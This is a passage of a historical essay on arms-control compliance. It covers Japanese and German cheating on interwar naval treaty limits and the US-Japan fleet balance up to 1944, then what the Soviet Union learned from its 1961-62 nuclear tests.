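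Japan similarly built naval tenders that it planned to convert into aircraft carriers and that did not count towards its carrier total. Two of them, laid down in 1934 and 1935, later became the carriers *Shōhō* and *Zuihō*. The navy also subsidised two large passenger liners that became *Junyō* and *Hiyō*, but the yards laid these down only in 1939, when Japan was free to build carriers openly.

Preparations like these were a form of latent capacity. They had an advantage over hidden tonnage, because Japan did not have to lie about a tender that really worked as a tender. They let Japan enlarge its fleet sooner, but conversion took time, so they did not give it a sudden lead when the treaties ended. The first of these carriers entered service four years after the limits lapsed, and the cruisers kept their smaller guns for at least two years.

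### What outsiders knew

A ship displaces its own weight in water, so an observer who knows its length, beam, draught and hull shape can estimate its displacement. Length and beam are fairly easy to judge from outside, but draught is harder because most of the hull's depth is under water and the draught changes with the amount of fuel aboard. In the German memorandum, the draught reported to Britain for the *Bismarck* differs from the real one by 79 centimetres. An observer who misjudged the draught by 10 centimetres would have misjudged the displacement by about 850 tons.

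Raeder had a similar view of what Germany could hide. When his lawyer asked whether any foreign expert who saw *Scharnhorst* would realise that a planned 10,000 tons had become 26,000, he answered, "Yes, of course." Germany declared the increase to 26,000 tons but concealed a further 5,300 tons.

False figures could still look odd, because a ship with an understated draught seems too long and broad for the depth of its hull. Experts noticed this at least twice. According to Warshipsresearch's *Japanese heavy cruiser Mogami harassed* (2017), the American journal *Proceedings* remarked in July 1937 that *Mogami* was extremely long and wide for so shallow a draught, and took this to be typical of Japanese shipbuilding. In Britain, the Director of Naval Construction concluded from *Bismarck*'s notified dimensions that Germany meant to use the ship against Russia in the shallow Baltic. Kriegsmarinemsw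 (2015) adds that by early 1937 some naval intelligence officers thought that the Germans were probably lying and that the ship was much bigger.

British officials may have had better evidence about Italy. In August 1936 an explosion of aviation fuel damaged *Gorizia* off Spain and forced it into Gibraltar for repairs. Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog, claims that dockyard staff found the ship grossly overweight and told their superiors, but that Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised it with Rome. The story is plausible because a dockyard can examine a hull far more closely than an attaché can, but a blog is weak evidence of what Eden knew.

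American officers relied on their attachés and rarely complained of having too little information, except about Japan's Pacific islands, which they suspected Japan of fortifying in breach of the Washington treaty. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that Japanese records did not support this suspicion. The suspicion still helped convince American officials that Japan would not keep any treaty, and Japan was in fact cheating on cruisers.

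Governments had reasons not to pursue their suspicions of cheating. For much of the period they had little to check a cruiser against, because the Washington treaty's reporting duty did not cover cruisers, as the British Prime Minister told Parliament in 1924 (Hansard, 1924). A proven violation would have released the other parties from their obligations, which was of little use to a government that did not want to spend more on ships. Weapons and Warfare suggests that British leaders trusted Germany's figures partly because doubting them was expensive and awkward for appeasement. Britain was also still trying to bring Italy into the 1936 treaty, which Italy joined only in December 1938 (Hall, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, 1982). Iklé's worry about what follows detection applies here, though governments could avoid the problem earlier by not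 looking hard enough to be sure of a violation.

### How much the cheating mattered

The most striking evidence that the violation mattered comes from the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, when *Nachi* and another Myōkō-class cruiser, *Haguro*, met an Allied squadron of similar size. A torpedo from *Haguro* blew up a Dutch destroyer. That night the two cruisers fired twelve more torpedoes, which sank two Dutch cruisers and killed the Allied commander. The naval staff had put torpedoes back into the design when it knowingly broke the limit, as part of changes that it expected to add only 500 tons. By tonnage, this was one of the smallest violations of the period.

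Japan also benefited that day from having twenty 8-inch guns against the Allies' twelve working ones, and from unusually good torpedoes. It had been free to add any weapon since the start of 1937, so it could have fitted torpedoes lawfully well before the war. Cheating in the 1920s gave it the same ships some years sooner, in peacetime.

Declaring false weights could also let Japan build extra ships, because the London treaty limited its total cruiser tonnage. The naval staff planned six cruisers, the four Mogamis and two more, from an allowance of 50,955 tons. If each really weighed 11,000 tons, that allowance covered only four. Two extra cruisers are a bigger gain than thicker armour or a few more torpedo tubes, and weighing any single ship would have understated that gain.

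Germany gained less in this way. Raeder's lawyer put Germany's battleship allowance at 183,750 tons, of which three older ships used about 34,000. The four new battleships total 146,000 tons at the weights in the 1938 memorandum, which just fits within the remainder. Britain and Germany also agreed in June 1938 to raise the limit for a single battleship to 45,000 tons, so *Bismarck* would have been legal if Germany had declared its true size. Hall even suggests that the agreement helped Britain, because knowing the planned size of the German fleet may have kept Britain from spending money on battleships when it needed that money for aircraft. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a limit can help a compliant state even when the other side cheats.

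The total Japanese excess was also small next to the ships the United States and Britain chose not to build. By the figures above, the eight Myōkō and Mogami cruisers were together between 15,000 and 17,500 tons over their declared weight. The London treaty allowed the United States 526,200 tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. An American shortfall of little more than 3 per cent would have cancelled out Japan's gain from these ships, at least in tonnage.

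The real shortfall was probably larger. Hall finds that for the first four years of the London treaty both countries stayed well below their limits in these classes. Neither expected war soon, and both wanted to save some tonnage for newer ships. They also hoped that the next conference would lower the limits, which would have made new ships a waste. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London, later blamed Congress, the President and public opinion, not the treaty, for the missing ships. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) quotes him and notes that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach full treaty strength until 1942.

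## What fleet totals show after the naval treaties lapsed

Japan's navy was strongest relative to the American navy around the end of 1941, five years after the treaties lapsed. By its own estimate, it had 70 to 75 per cent of American strength at that point, compared with 64 per cent under the treaty ceilings. It expected to fall to 30 per cent or less by 1944, which was one reason Japan went to war when it did. But Japan already had about 70 per cent in 1936, because the United States had built so little in the treaty years, and leaving the treaties therefore seems to have gained it little.

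### The balance from 1932 to 1944

The counts in the table below cover different sets of ships, so only large changes are meaningful. The 1932 counts cover only ships not yet old enough to be replaced under the treaties. They come from a Senate committee, as cited in Andrade's 1966 doctoral thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*. The 1937 counts come from *A Bigger Navy*, a Washington correspondent's report printed in a New Zealand newspaper in January 1938. The counts from 1941 onwards are the Japanese navy's estimates, taken from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a post-war history of its planning.

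| Date | Ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1932 | Carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines in service | 360,570 | 379,483 | 105% |
| February 1932 | The same classes, under construction | 95,100 | 86,243 | 91% |
| December 1936 | Treaty ceilings, all classes | 1,186,200 | 763,050 | 64% |
| December 1937 | All classes, built and building, on Japan's declared figures | 1,418,895 | 824,360 | 58% |
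| December 1937 | The same, with undeclared ships that American officials suspected | 1,418,895 | 1,119,000 | 79% |
| Late 1941 | All classes in service | no total given | no total given | 70 to 75% |
| Late 1941 | Under construction or planned | over 1,900,000 | under 320,000 | about 17% |
| 1943 (forecast) | All classes | no total given | no total given | 50% at best |
| 1944 (forecast) | All classes | no total given | no total given | 30% or less |

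In February 1932 the American and Japanese navies each had three carriers and eight heavy cruisers in service. Japan had more light cruisers (17 to 10), destroyers (80 to 69) and submarines (67 to 65). These figures exclude battleships, in which the Washington treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the American total. With battleships included, the ratio of the American fleet to the Japanese was close to 10:7 in 1936. Japan's share was lower if unfinished ships were also counted, because American yards were busy by then.

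The higher figure for 1937 was probably too high. American officials had inferred the undeclared ships from an Italian newspaper report that seemed to confirm their own information. They thought Japan had laid down three battleships of 46,000 tons, seven light cruisers and 43 destroyers since January. *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)* lists two battleships, 18 destroyers and no cruisers in Japan's programme for that year. Some ships from earlier programmes were still to come, but hardly enough to account for the difference.

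Japan was better placed in the Pacific than the overall ratio for 1941 suggests, because the United States also kept ships in the Atlantic. The Japanese navy estimated that the US Pacific Fleet had 11 battleships, 5 carriers, 30 cruisers, 84 destroyers and 30 submarines, totaling 911,575 tons. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, puts Japan's combat tonnage at over one million by 1940 and judges its navy more powerful than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined.

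### The building programmes

Japan began preparing for larger battleships well before the treaties ended. According to Navypedia, it made the basic decision in 1934 to disregard the 35,000-ton limit. Designing a larger ship broke no rule as long as no yard laid one down. By July 1936 the designers had a plan for a ship of 65,200 tons in trial condition, according to Wikipedia. The Kure navy yard laid down the first one, *Yamato*, on 4 November 1937. The yard deepened a dock for the work and roofed part of it to block the view. *Yamato* entered service on 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

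The Third Replenishment Programme, of 1937, paid for the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*, two large carriers of the Shōkaku class, 18 destroyers and 15 submarines. A Fourth Programme in 1939 added two more ships of the Yamato class. This seems to be the plan that the navy minister, Yonai Mitsumasa, presented to parliament's budget committee as a way to equal the strongest naval power within six years. *Time* reported that nobody took him very literally, because nations that start ahead tend to stay ahead.

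The American recovery also began before the treaties lapsed. In 1933 Roosevelt set aside $238 million of unemployment relief for the navy, which paid for 32 ships. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 then authorised building up to the treaty limits. Walsh (1944), chairman of the Senate's naval committee, points out in his history *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* that authorising ships does not necessarily fund them. He adds that most of the new ships replaced old ones, so the fleet became more modern but not much larger.

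Congress first went beyond the treaty totals on 17 May 1938, with the second Vinson Act. The act raised the permitted tonnage of warships by about 23 per cent and the number of naval aircraft from 2,050 to at least 3,000. The reasons for the increase included the suspected Japanese programme and the sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* by Japanese aircraft in China the previous December. Even so, 100 members of the House and 28 senators voted against the act.

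The largest increases came after Germany's victories in western Europe. Congress passed expansion acts on 14 June and 19 July 1940. The second, the Two-Ocean Navy Act, authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than Japan's entire fleet. Barrett (2005) reports in *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building* that by 7 December 1941 the United States had 343 warships in commission and another 344 under construction.

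Congress took more than 16 months after the treaties lapsed to authorise a fleet above the old limits, and three and a half years to authorise one that Japan could not match. The fall of France, rather than Japan, prompted the largest authorisation. Barrett identifies France's defeat as the point when military need overrode the economic and political objections to building. If Europe had stayed at peace, Japan might have kept its improved position for longer.

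### Why Japan's share peaked in 1941

A destroyer could take less than a year to build, but a battleship or carrier could take more than three. The large ships Japan ordered in 1937 were therefore joining its fleet in 1941, while most of those Congress authorised in the summer of 1940 could not enter service before 1943.

Japanese planners estimated that American shipbuilding capacity was well over three times Japan's, and would be five or six times if the United States mass-produced ships and converted merchant vessels. Japan's existing programme would add 130,000 tons a year until the end of 1944. The planners doubted that Japan could build even 200,000 tons a year, and thought the whole economy could support 300,000 at most.

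A rough calculation supports the direction of the navy's forecast. If Japan had one million tons in service, equal to 70 per cent of the American total, finishing every ship under construction or planned would have reduced that ratio to about 40 per cent. The navy expected an even lower ratio in 1944, presumably because it allowed for further American orders.

Japan's military leaders raised these expectations in the debate about going to war. On 5 November 1941 the army's chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, told a conference before the emperor that every day of delay would put Japan at a greater disadvantage. His first reason was that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. He also expected American defences in the Philippines to improve quickly, and feared that by spring Japan might have to fight in the north as well. The navy's chief of staff,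 Nagano Osami, had said the day before that Japan had a good chance in the opening battles if war began in early December, but that nobody could tell whether it would win several years later. The history that quotes these speeches was written after the war, so hindsight may have sharpened its numerical forecasts, but the speeches contain much the same argument.

Oil probably had more influence on the timing of Japan's attack than the naval balance did. On 26 July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which left it without the dollars to buy fuel. Nagano told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and the head of Japan's Planning Board expected the blockade to cause collapse within two years. Morton notes that as late as 1940 Japan had no specific plans for war against a coalition of Western powers, although he thinks its navy was already stronger than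 theirs in the Pacific. So a favourable naval balance had not been enough to make Japan plan an attack. The embargo forced it to choose soon between war and concessions, and the American building programme made postponing a war look worse.

Having chosen war, Japan also needed a way to end it before the new American ships arrived. Aizawa, in *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*, finds that Japan's only war strategy was a draft proposal for hastening the end of the fighting, which its leaders adopted on 15 November, about three weeks before they attacked.

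### What observers had predicted

In January 1936, several observers foresaw that the United States would win a building race. *The Withdrawal*, a newspaper report on Japan's walkout from the London conference, quotes British naval correspondent Hector Bywater's forecast that the American programme would produce the world's greatest navy by 1942. The Spectator's *Japan and the Naval Conference* (1936) predicted that the United States would keep at least its existing margin, while Japan strained its finances for "a doubtful advantage". Japanese newspapers said they did not fear a race, though the country's financiers were uneasy about the budget.

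The forecasters were right about what the United States could build but too confident about when it would do so. It did not begin to outbuild Japan decisively until 1940, and the ships arrived later still. The Spectator also warned that Japan might soon face a fortified American base 1,600 miles away at Guam, instead of 3,400 miles away at Hawaii, but Congress refused to pay even for a better harbour at Guam.

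### Three causes of American weakness

American naval officers and their supporters often blamed the treaties for the state of the fleet in the 1930s. The navy did lose ships to the treaties at first. According to Walsh, the United States scrapped about $300 million worth of vessels after 1922, including seven battleships and four battlecruisers still under construction. The pause in battleship building also kept it from replacing old ships, though it held back Japan too. In most other classes, the American navy was well below the limits, so they were not what kept it small.

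Congress and successive presidents had chosen not to build. Walsh counts 11 American warships laid down or funded between the Washington conference and January 1929, compared with 125 Japanese ones. He was a leading advocate of a larger navy, and he counts a small submarine the same as a cruiser. But other figures also show a large gap. In early 1932 the Secretary of the Navy said that reaching treaty strength in modern ships by the end of 1936 would take another 287,330 tons of carriers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. That was more than two-fifths of the American allowance for carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and at least 16 times the combined excess weight of Japan's Myōkō and Mogami cruisers.

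Navy supporters tried repeatedly to get these ships. In 1930 the Senate defeated Walsh's resolution, which favoured substantially completing the treaty fleet by the end of 1936, and Congress did not act on a House bill with the same aim. In January 1932 Carl Vinson proposed 120 ships for $616 million, but his committee kept the bill off the floor because of the depression. In May the Senate passed a similar bill 44 to 21, but the House ignored it. President Hoover hoped for further disarmament and did not regard warships as acceptable public works. Andrade argues that the 1930 treaty had given the United States an opportunity, since the country could expand its fleet considerably while Britain and Japan could not.

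By December 1937 the United States had reached its old treaty limits in carriers and heavy cruisers, counting ships still under construction, but remained 60,000 tons short in modern destroyers. Walsh's claim that every other great power had "a decided advantage" when the treaties expired is therefore too strong, at least for Japan, though it fits the age of the ships better than their total tonnage.

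The ban on fortifying Pacific bases was a separate problem that the American navy could not solve by building ships. In 1919 a board of army and navy officers had recommended a first-class base at Guam, but the Washington treaty prevented it. The ban ended with the treaty. In December 1938 another board, under Admiral Hepburn, reported that Guam was practically defenceless and that a strong base there would make the Philippines almost safe from a major attack. The navy then asked for only $5 million, for a breakwater, dredging and seaplane facilities. The House struck out the money on 23 February 1939 by 205 votes to 168.

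Admiral Leahy, the chief of naval operations, estimated that making Guam difficult to capture would cost about $80 million and making it really safe would cost $200 million or more. Since the House would not spend $5 million on the harbour two years after the ban ended, an earlier Congress seems unlikely to have spent 40 times as much without the ban. The vote is not conclusive, because some members opposed the harbour because they saw it as a first step towards a fortress, and Congress never voted on fortification itself. An earlier Congress might also have worried less about provoking Japan.

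### If there had been no treaty

Andrade doubts that the United States would have finished the large battleship programme it began in 1916, given the attitude of Congress, the public and most presidents. Even if it had, he thinks Japan would probably have built well over three-fifths of the American total.

Figures for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose total tonnage no treaty limited until 1930, give some support to this. By February 1932 Japan had 396,856 tons of modern ships in these classes, built and building, and the United States had 364,370. Japan had started with a smaller navy overall but now had a slight lead in these ships. The comparison leaves out many older American destroyers, but those were left over from the First World War and would soon need replacing.

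Katō Tomosaburō, the head of Japan's delegation in 1921, saw that a limit could help the weaker side because the Americans would have to reduce their fleet in return for Japan's restraint, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His argument depends on the United States otherwise building much more, which Andrade assumes it would not have done.

Congress might have approved more ships if Japan had been openly building battleships. Walsh thought the treaty had made the country complacent by encouraging the idea that America should disarm first as an example to others. President Harding had also been ready to threaten a building race if the Washington talks failed. But many naval bills failed even after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, which suggests that only very strong alarm about Japan would have changed votes. Without a treaty, Japan's navy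 would probably have been stronger relative to America's in the 1920s and 1930s, and the United States would still have had the industry to outbuild it later.

Historians have disagreed for decades about whether countries were better off under the naval treaties. The U.S. Naval Institute contrasts Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote that the American navy would have been better prepared without any of the treaties, with Japanese post-war historians who thought that Japan had prospered under them and might have avoided war by keeping them.

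### Britain and the escalator clause

Britain had to plan for Germany and Italy in Europe as well as Japan in Asia. It decided to limit the European fleets by separate agreements, keep a base at Singapore, and send the main fleet there if Japan became a threat. This left the defence of the Far East dependent on peace in Europe. At the end of November 1941, after two years of war with Germany, the Japanese navy counted only one battleship, four light cruisers, four destroyers and 15 submarines in Britain's Asiatic fleet, with two carriers, three heavy cruisers and eight destroyers in the East Indies.

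The treaties were only partly to blame for this weakness. Britain responded quickly when the old totals lapsed, and by December 1937 it had 11 carriers built or building, totaling 94,350 tons more than its former limit. But in 1941 it lacked a fleet that could fight in Europe and Asia at once. The treaties may have done more harm to its thinking. The U.S. Naval Institute reports an argument that they prolonged British superiority and so reinforced the admirals' conservatism, which led them to rely too heavily on battleships and Singapore.

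The London treaty of 1936 gave its signatories some protection against outsiders such as Japan. Its escalator clause let a signatory, after notifying and consulting the others, exceed the limits on individual ships if a country outside the treaty did so. No government had ever invoked the similar clause in the 1930 treaty. The signatories used the new one in 1938 to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000, after Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ones than the treaty allowed.

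The clause let the compliant states respond to Japan without abandoning the rest of the treaty. But they had to know what Japan was building, and Japan had hidden it well. Trench Art's *Japan's Super Battleships Were Awesome—And a Waste* reports that the United States did not have good intelligence on the size and guns of the Yamato class until 1944. The new limit was close to the 46,000 tons American officials had heard about, but far below the ships' actual tonnage.

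### What Japan gained

When the treaties lapsed, Japan had gained almost nothing in ships. It had not yet laid down *Yamato*, its conversions were years away, and its fleet was already at about 70 per cent of American tonnage because the United States had not used its full allowance. Leaving the treaties freed Japan to keep that share as the Americans built up to the treaty limits. Had Japan stayed, its share would have fallen towards 64 per cent. Its 70 to 75 per cent share in 1941 was therefore perhaps 6 to 11 percentage points higher than it would have been if both sides had built to the treaty limits.

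The gain was also short-lived. If the Japanese navy's forecast of 50 per cent for 1943 was right, Japan's share would have fallen below the treaty level within about two years of its peak. Even if Japan had stayed in the treaty system, it would probably have been free to build from September 1939, when Britain went to war with Germany and denounced the remaining naval treaties. On that assumption, withdrawal gave Japan less than three extra years of unrestricted building.

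Japan made military use of some of the ships it built after the treaties lapsed. The carriers *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, from the 1937 programme, were two of the six that attacked Pearl Harbor. The treaty limits would have ruled them out, because Japan's declared carriers already exceeded its allowance of 81,000 tons. In the months after the attack, Japan conquered most of South-East Asia. But it went on to lose the war, which it might not have fought if it had stayed in the treaties.

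Japan gained much less from the Yamato-class battleships that leaving the treaties allowed it to build. It ordered five and completed two as battleships, but their reduced mobility limited what they could do. American aircraft sank both. Japan converted the third, *Shinano*, into a carrier, and an American submarine sank her on her maiden voyage (U.S. Naval Institute, 1951).

Tonnage also leaves out aircraft, which did much to decide the war. At the end of 1941 the Japanese navy had 3,300 operational aircraft. It estimated that the United States had about 5,500 naval aircraft, but thought that American commitments elsewhere left no more than 2,600 planes, army and navy together, for immediate use against Japan. It therefore expected to win the first air battles. For 1942 it forecast production of 4,000 aircraft for itself and 47,900 for the United States, and for 1944, 12,000 against more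 than 100,000. The Japanese figures exclude army planes because their crews could not operate over the sea. On these forecasts, Japan's position would worsen even faster in aircraft than in ships.

Tonnage ratios also do not show how well each navy had prepared to use its ships. Japan started with better torpedoes and had gained combat experience in China. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Japanese navy focused so much on ratios and on one decisive battle that it neglected intelligence and defence against submarines. American officers had too few ships and no fortified bases in the western Pacific, so they worked on longer-range submarines and carriers and on ways to cross the ocean without those bases. Their submarines later did great damage to the merchant shipping that Japan had failed to protect.

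## What the Soviet Union learned from its tests of 1961–62

By ending the test moratorium, the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in much of hydrogen bomb design and moved ahead in the largest bombs. It also collected data on high-altitude explosions, which matter for missile defence, though American experts disagreed about how much it had learned from them. These gains did little to change the military balance then, because the Soviet Union had few missiles or bombers that could reach the United States.

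### The decision and the preparations

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, writes in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would mainly benefit the United States and would endanger the talks on a test ban. At the meal that followed, Khrushchev replied that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov wrote this account many years later, after he had become a dissident, but it suggests that at least one leading designer saw no urgent need for the tests.

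The Soviet government publicly blamed NATO, the French tests and West German rearmament for its decision to resume testing. Time reported that Khrushchev privately told two visiting British politicians he wanted to shock the West into negotiating over Germany. Burr and Montford add that the Soviet military had been pressing him to end the moratorium. He may well have had both motives, since the tests would be useful to his generals whether or not they frightened the West over Berlin.

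Preparations had begun well before July. Herbert Scoville of the CIA told senior American officials on 22 November 1961 that he thought Soviet designers had worked hard on new weapons ever since 1958, according to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. He said the logistical work for the series had probably started in the spring of 1961, and the heavy build-up in the Arctic in July.

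During the moratorium, the Soviet Union built a large new range for explosions of around 100 megatons on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, according to *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005). (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is a thousandth of that.) Tunnelling for underground tests began there in 1960. The review draws mainly on Russian books and papers published after 1987.

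The United States had declared itself free to test from January 1960, so the Soviet Union had good reason to prepare as a precaution. Its preparations broke no promise, and they don't show that it had always meant to resume first. But they made its head start much more valuable, because it already had the designs and the test range it needed to carry out dozens of tests in the autumn of 1961.

### What a state learns from testing

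The most basic result of a test is proof that a warhead works. Designers can calculate how a new warhead should behave, but their calculations become less reliable the more it differs from anything they have tested.

Tests also help designers get more explosive power from a given weight. A lighter warhead may fit on a smaller missile that is easier to move or hide, or the same missile can carry several warheads, or decoys to confuse the defence. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, explained this to Kennedy in a letter of 29 November 1961, which the Office of the Historian also prints.

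Seaborg's letter gave as much attention to the effects of explosions on other equipment. A defender might use a nuclear explosion to destroy an incoming warhead, so an attacker wants to know how much its warheads can withstand. The explosion can also interfere with radar and radio, so the defender wants to know whether its radar will still work after its own first shot. Scientists can measure much of this only by setting off explosions in or above the atmosphere.

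Seaborg added that a single test rarely leads to a major advance, since designers build on each result in turn.

### The size of the two series

The test counts below come from the Arms Control Association. The yields come from *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a paper that the American environmental group NRDC based on Russia's official list of tests.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Soviet yield (megatons) |
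|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 86.4 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 133.8 |

The tests of 1961 and 1962 released 77 per cent of the energy of all Soviet nuclear tests from 1949 to 1990. The Soviet Union had started well behind the United States in total tests and never took the lead. By the end of 1958 it had carried out 83 tests to the American 194, or 43 per cent as many. By the end of 1962 the totals were 221 and 300, or 74 per cent. The Soviet Union had then carried out more tests since the moratorium, 138 to 106, but the United States passed it in 1963 with another 47 while the Soviet Union held none.

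The largest bomb in history exploded over Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961. According to Khalturin and colleagues, it weighed 26 tons and was too big to fit inside a Tu-95 heavy bomber, so the crew carried it partly outside the fuselage. They dropped it by parachute from 10.5 kilometres, and it went off about three minutes later at a height of roughly 4 kilometres. The explosion destroyed every building in a settlement 55 kilometres away and broke some windows up to 900 kilometres away.

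Official Russian publications give the yield of the Tsar Bomba, tested in October 1961, as 50 megatons. Earlier Russian accounts gave 58, which Khalturin and colleagues think is more reliable because it came from people who worked on the test. With a full load of nuclear fuel, the design could have reached about 100 megatons.

The Soviet Union never deployed this bomb. It had little military use, because the area a blast destroys grows only with about the two-thirds power of the yield. Five 10-megaton bombs would destroy roughly 70 per cent more ground than one 50-megaton bomb, and would be much easier to deliver. When the tests resumed, *Time* pointed out that a single well-aimed 20-megaton bomb could already destroy any major city.

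Other tests had more practical results. They checked a whole weapon, including its guidance and fuse, which an ordinary warhead test does not. In October 1961 a submarine fired nuclear torpedoes at targets off Novaya Zemlya, and the weapon then entered service. In August 1962 a nuclear anti-ship missile launched by a bomber about 200 kilometres away struck within about 5 metres of its target. Four of the warheads that exploded over the Barents Sea between 1957 and 1962 were carried by intercontinental missiles fired from south-east Siberia.

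NRDC identifies five explosions that were probably part of Soviet work on missile defence. Two, of 1.2 kilotons each, took place on 27 October 1961. The other three, of 300 kilotons each, took place on 22 October, 28 October and 1 November 1962, during and just after the Cuban missile crisis.

### How the Americans studied the tests

American scientists had to work out what the Soviet devices were like from the radioactive debris of the explosions. Aircraft collected the debris, and chemists measured the isotopes in it (forms of an element that differ in atomic weight). One useful isotope was beryllium-7, which forms in certain nuclear reactions involving lithium, a fuel in hydrogen bombs. From the amount of beryllium-7 and an estimate of how efficiently the fuel had burned, the scientists could infer what shares of the energy came from fusion and fission. By early 1963 they were also using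 the lithium-6 in the debris to check the efficiency estimate.

In 1962 the Americans gained further evidence by recording the electromagnetic pulses of explosions from relatively close by, at 600 to 1,200 kilometres. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), the expert panel that assessed the Soviet tests, reported in October that American equipment had done this for the first time. The records were clear for explosions above about 10,000 feet, but at much lower heights reflections from the ground usually confused the signal.

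These methods missed some tests. The panel's February 1963 report, which Gould passed on to the Pentagon (*Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense*, 1963), counted 44 Soviet tests in 1961 and 66 between August and December 1962. The later Russian list has 59 for all of 1961 and 79 for all of 1962. Most of the missing tests were presumably small. On 23 December 1962 the Soviet Union set off three explosions within half an hour. The first two were two minutes apart, and the analysts could not separate their debris or sound waves.

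American yield estimates were higher than the Russian figures. The panel estimated that the 1962 tests had totaled 130 megatons by early October and that the late December tests added at least 34 more. Russia's official list gives only 134 megatons for the whole year. Either the Americans overestimated or the list is too low, as Khalturin and colleagues think it is for the bomb of 30 October 1961.

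### The Bethe panel's findings

Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, chaired the panel. The other seven people who attended its meetings on the 1961 series came from the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. They were well qualified to judge a warhead, but their laboratories would benefit if the report persuaded Kennedy to resume atmospheric testing. Bethe supported a test ban, so his signature makes it less likely that they exaggerated.

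A draft summary of the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group's first meeting, in November 1961, said that Soviet devices weighing as little as 1,000 pounds produced as much yield for their weight as the best designs the United States could project from its 1958 tests. The group's full report, dated 16 January 1962, described a "highly sophisticated nuclear weapons technology". The report focused on the twelve tests between 1.5 and 5 megatons, which the group thought must have given Soviet scientists very solid knowledge of how thermonuclear weapons work.

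The panel thought three of these twelve devices were probably 1958 designs being proof-tested, and a fourth closely resembled another device from that year. At least two more were modest but significant improvements on 1958 designs. Three others left debris unlike that of the rest of the group and seem to have been the truly new designs.

The panel also found that the Soviet Union had tested nothing in the lightest class of thermonuclear warhead and would need more tests to match American technology there. The Soviet Union had made progress in smaller weapons with boosting, which adds a little fusion fuel to a fission bomb to increase its yield. More than half the small devices that left usable debris showed signs of boosting.

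The second series continued this work. By October 1962 about half the thermonuclear tests had yields of 3 to 6 megatons, compared with 1.5 to 3 the year before. According to the February 1963 report that Gould forwarded, Soviet designers had made considerable progress between 400 and 1,200 kilotons, a range suited to tactical or light missiles. They had still given weapons of intermediate yield less attention than the Americans had.

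### From technical findings to policy

American officials had begun to debate what the tests meant before the panel finished its work. At the November meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's volume, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked Seaborg how the two countries now compared. Seaborg said it was almost impossible to give a meaningful answer. He said the Soviet Union seemed to have caught up in some aspects of thermonuclear technology and had perhaps gone ahead, but nobody knew how the two compared in tactical weapons. Scoville said that the first tests his analysts had studied showed only moderate improvement and that the later ones were more significant.

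Seaborg also said he would be willing to freeze weapons technology where it stood in both countries. He worried more that the Soviet Union would spend several years under a treaty preparing another series of tests, then break the treaty to carry them out. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the United States should ask whether it had what it needed for its security, rather than whether it equalled the Soviet Union in every respect.

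Seaborg sounded more alarmed a week later, in the letter that asked Kennedy to approve new atmospheric tests. He wrote that in some areas the Soviet Union had achieved results that American scientists were not sure how to match. He warned that if it built on them with further tests while the United States made no substantial progress, the relative positions of the two countries could change drastically, and possibly decisively. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "Spell this out" in the margin. The request was fair, because the letter gives no example of how a better warhead would decide anything. Seaborg's readiness to accept a freeze probably better shows how serious he thought the existing gap was, since it worked against his own agency's case for testing.

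Kennedy took a middle position in a television address on 2 March 1962, when he announced that American atmospheric tests would resume in late April unless the Soviet Union first agreed to a treaty with inspection. He said that the Soviet Union had used more than half of its tests to work on new weapons, especially more powerful ones, and some high-altitude tests to seek information useful for missile defence. He judged that the tests had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. He saw a danger in what Soviet laboratories could do with the data over the next two or three years, and in another Soviet series if the West did not respond with tests of its own.

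### The dispute in the Senate

The last big public argument about the tests came in August and September 1963, when the Senate considered the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. If the Soviet Union had learned something important from atmospheric tests that the United States had not, the treaty would make it hard for the United States to catch up.

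Opponents of the 1963 test ban treaty thought the Soviet Union had gained from its tests. The physicist Edward Teller argued that it had used them to learn about missile defence. A Senate subcommittee under John Stennis concluded that Soviet designers had overtaken the Americans in very high-yield weapons and might also know more about weapon effects. Burr and Montford report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the administration in April that superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology required vigorous testing in all environments, though they later accepted the treaty on conditions.

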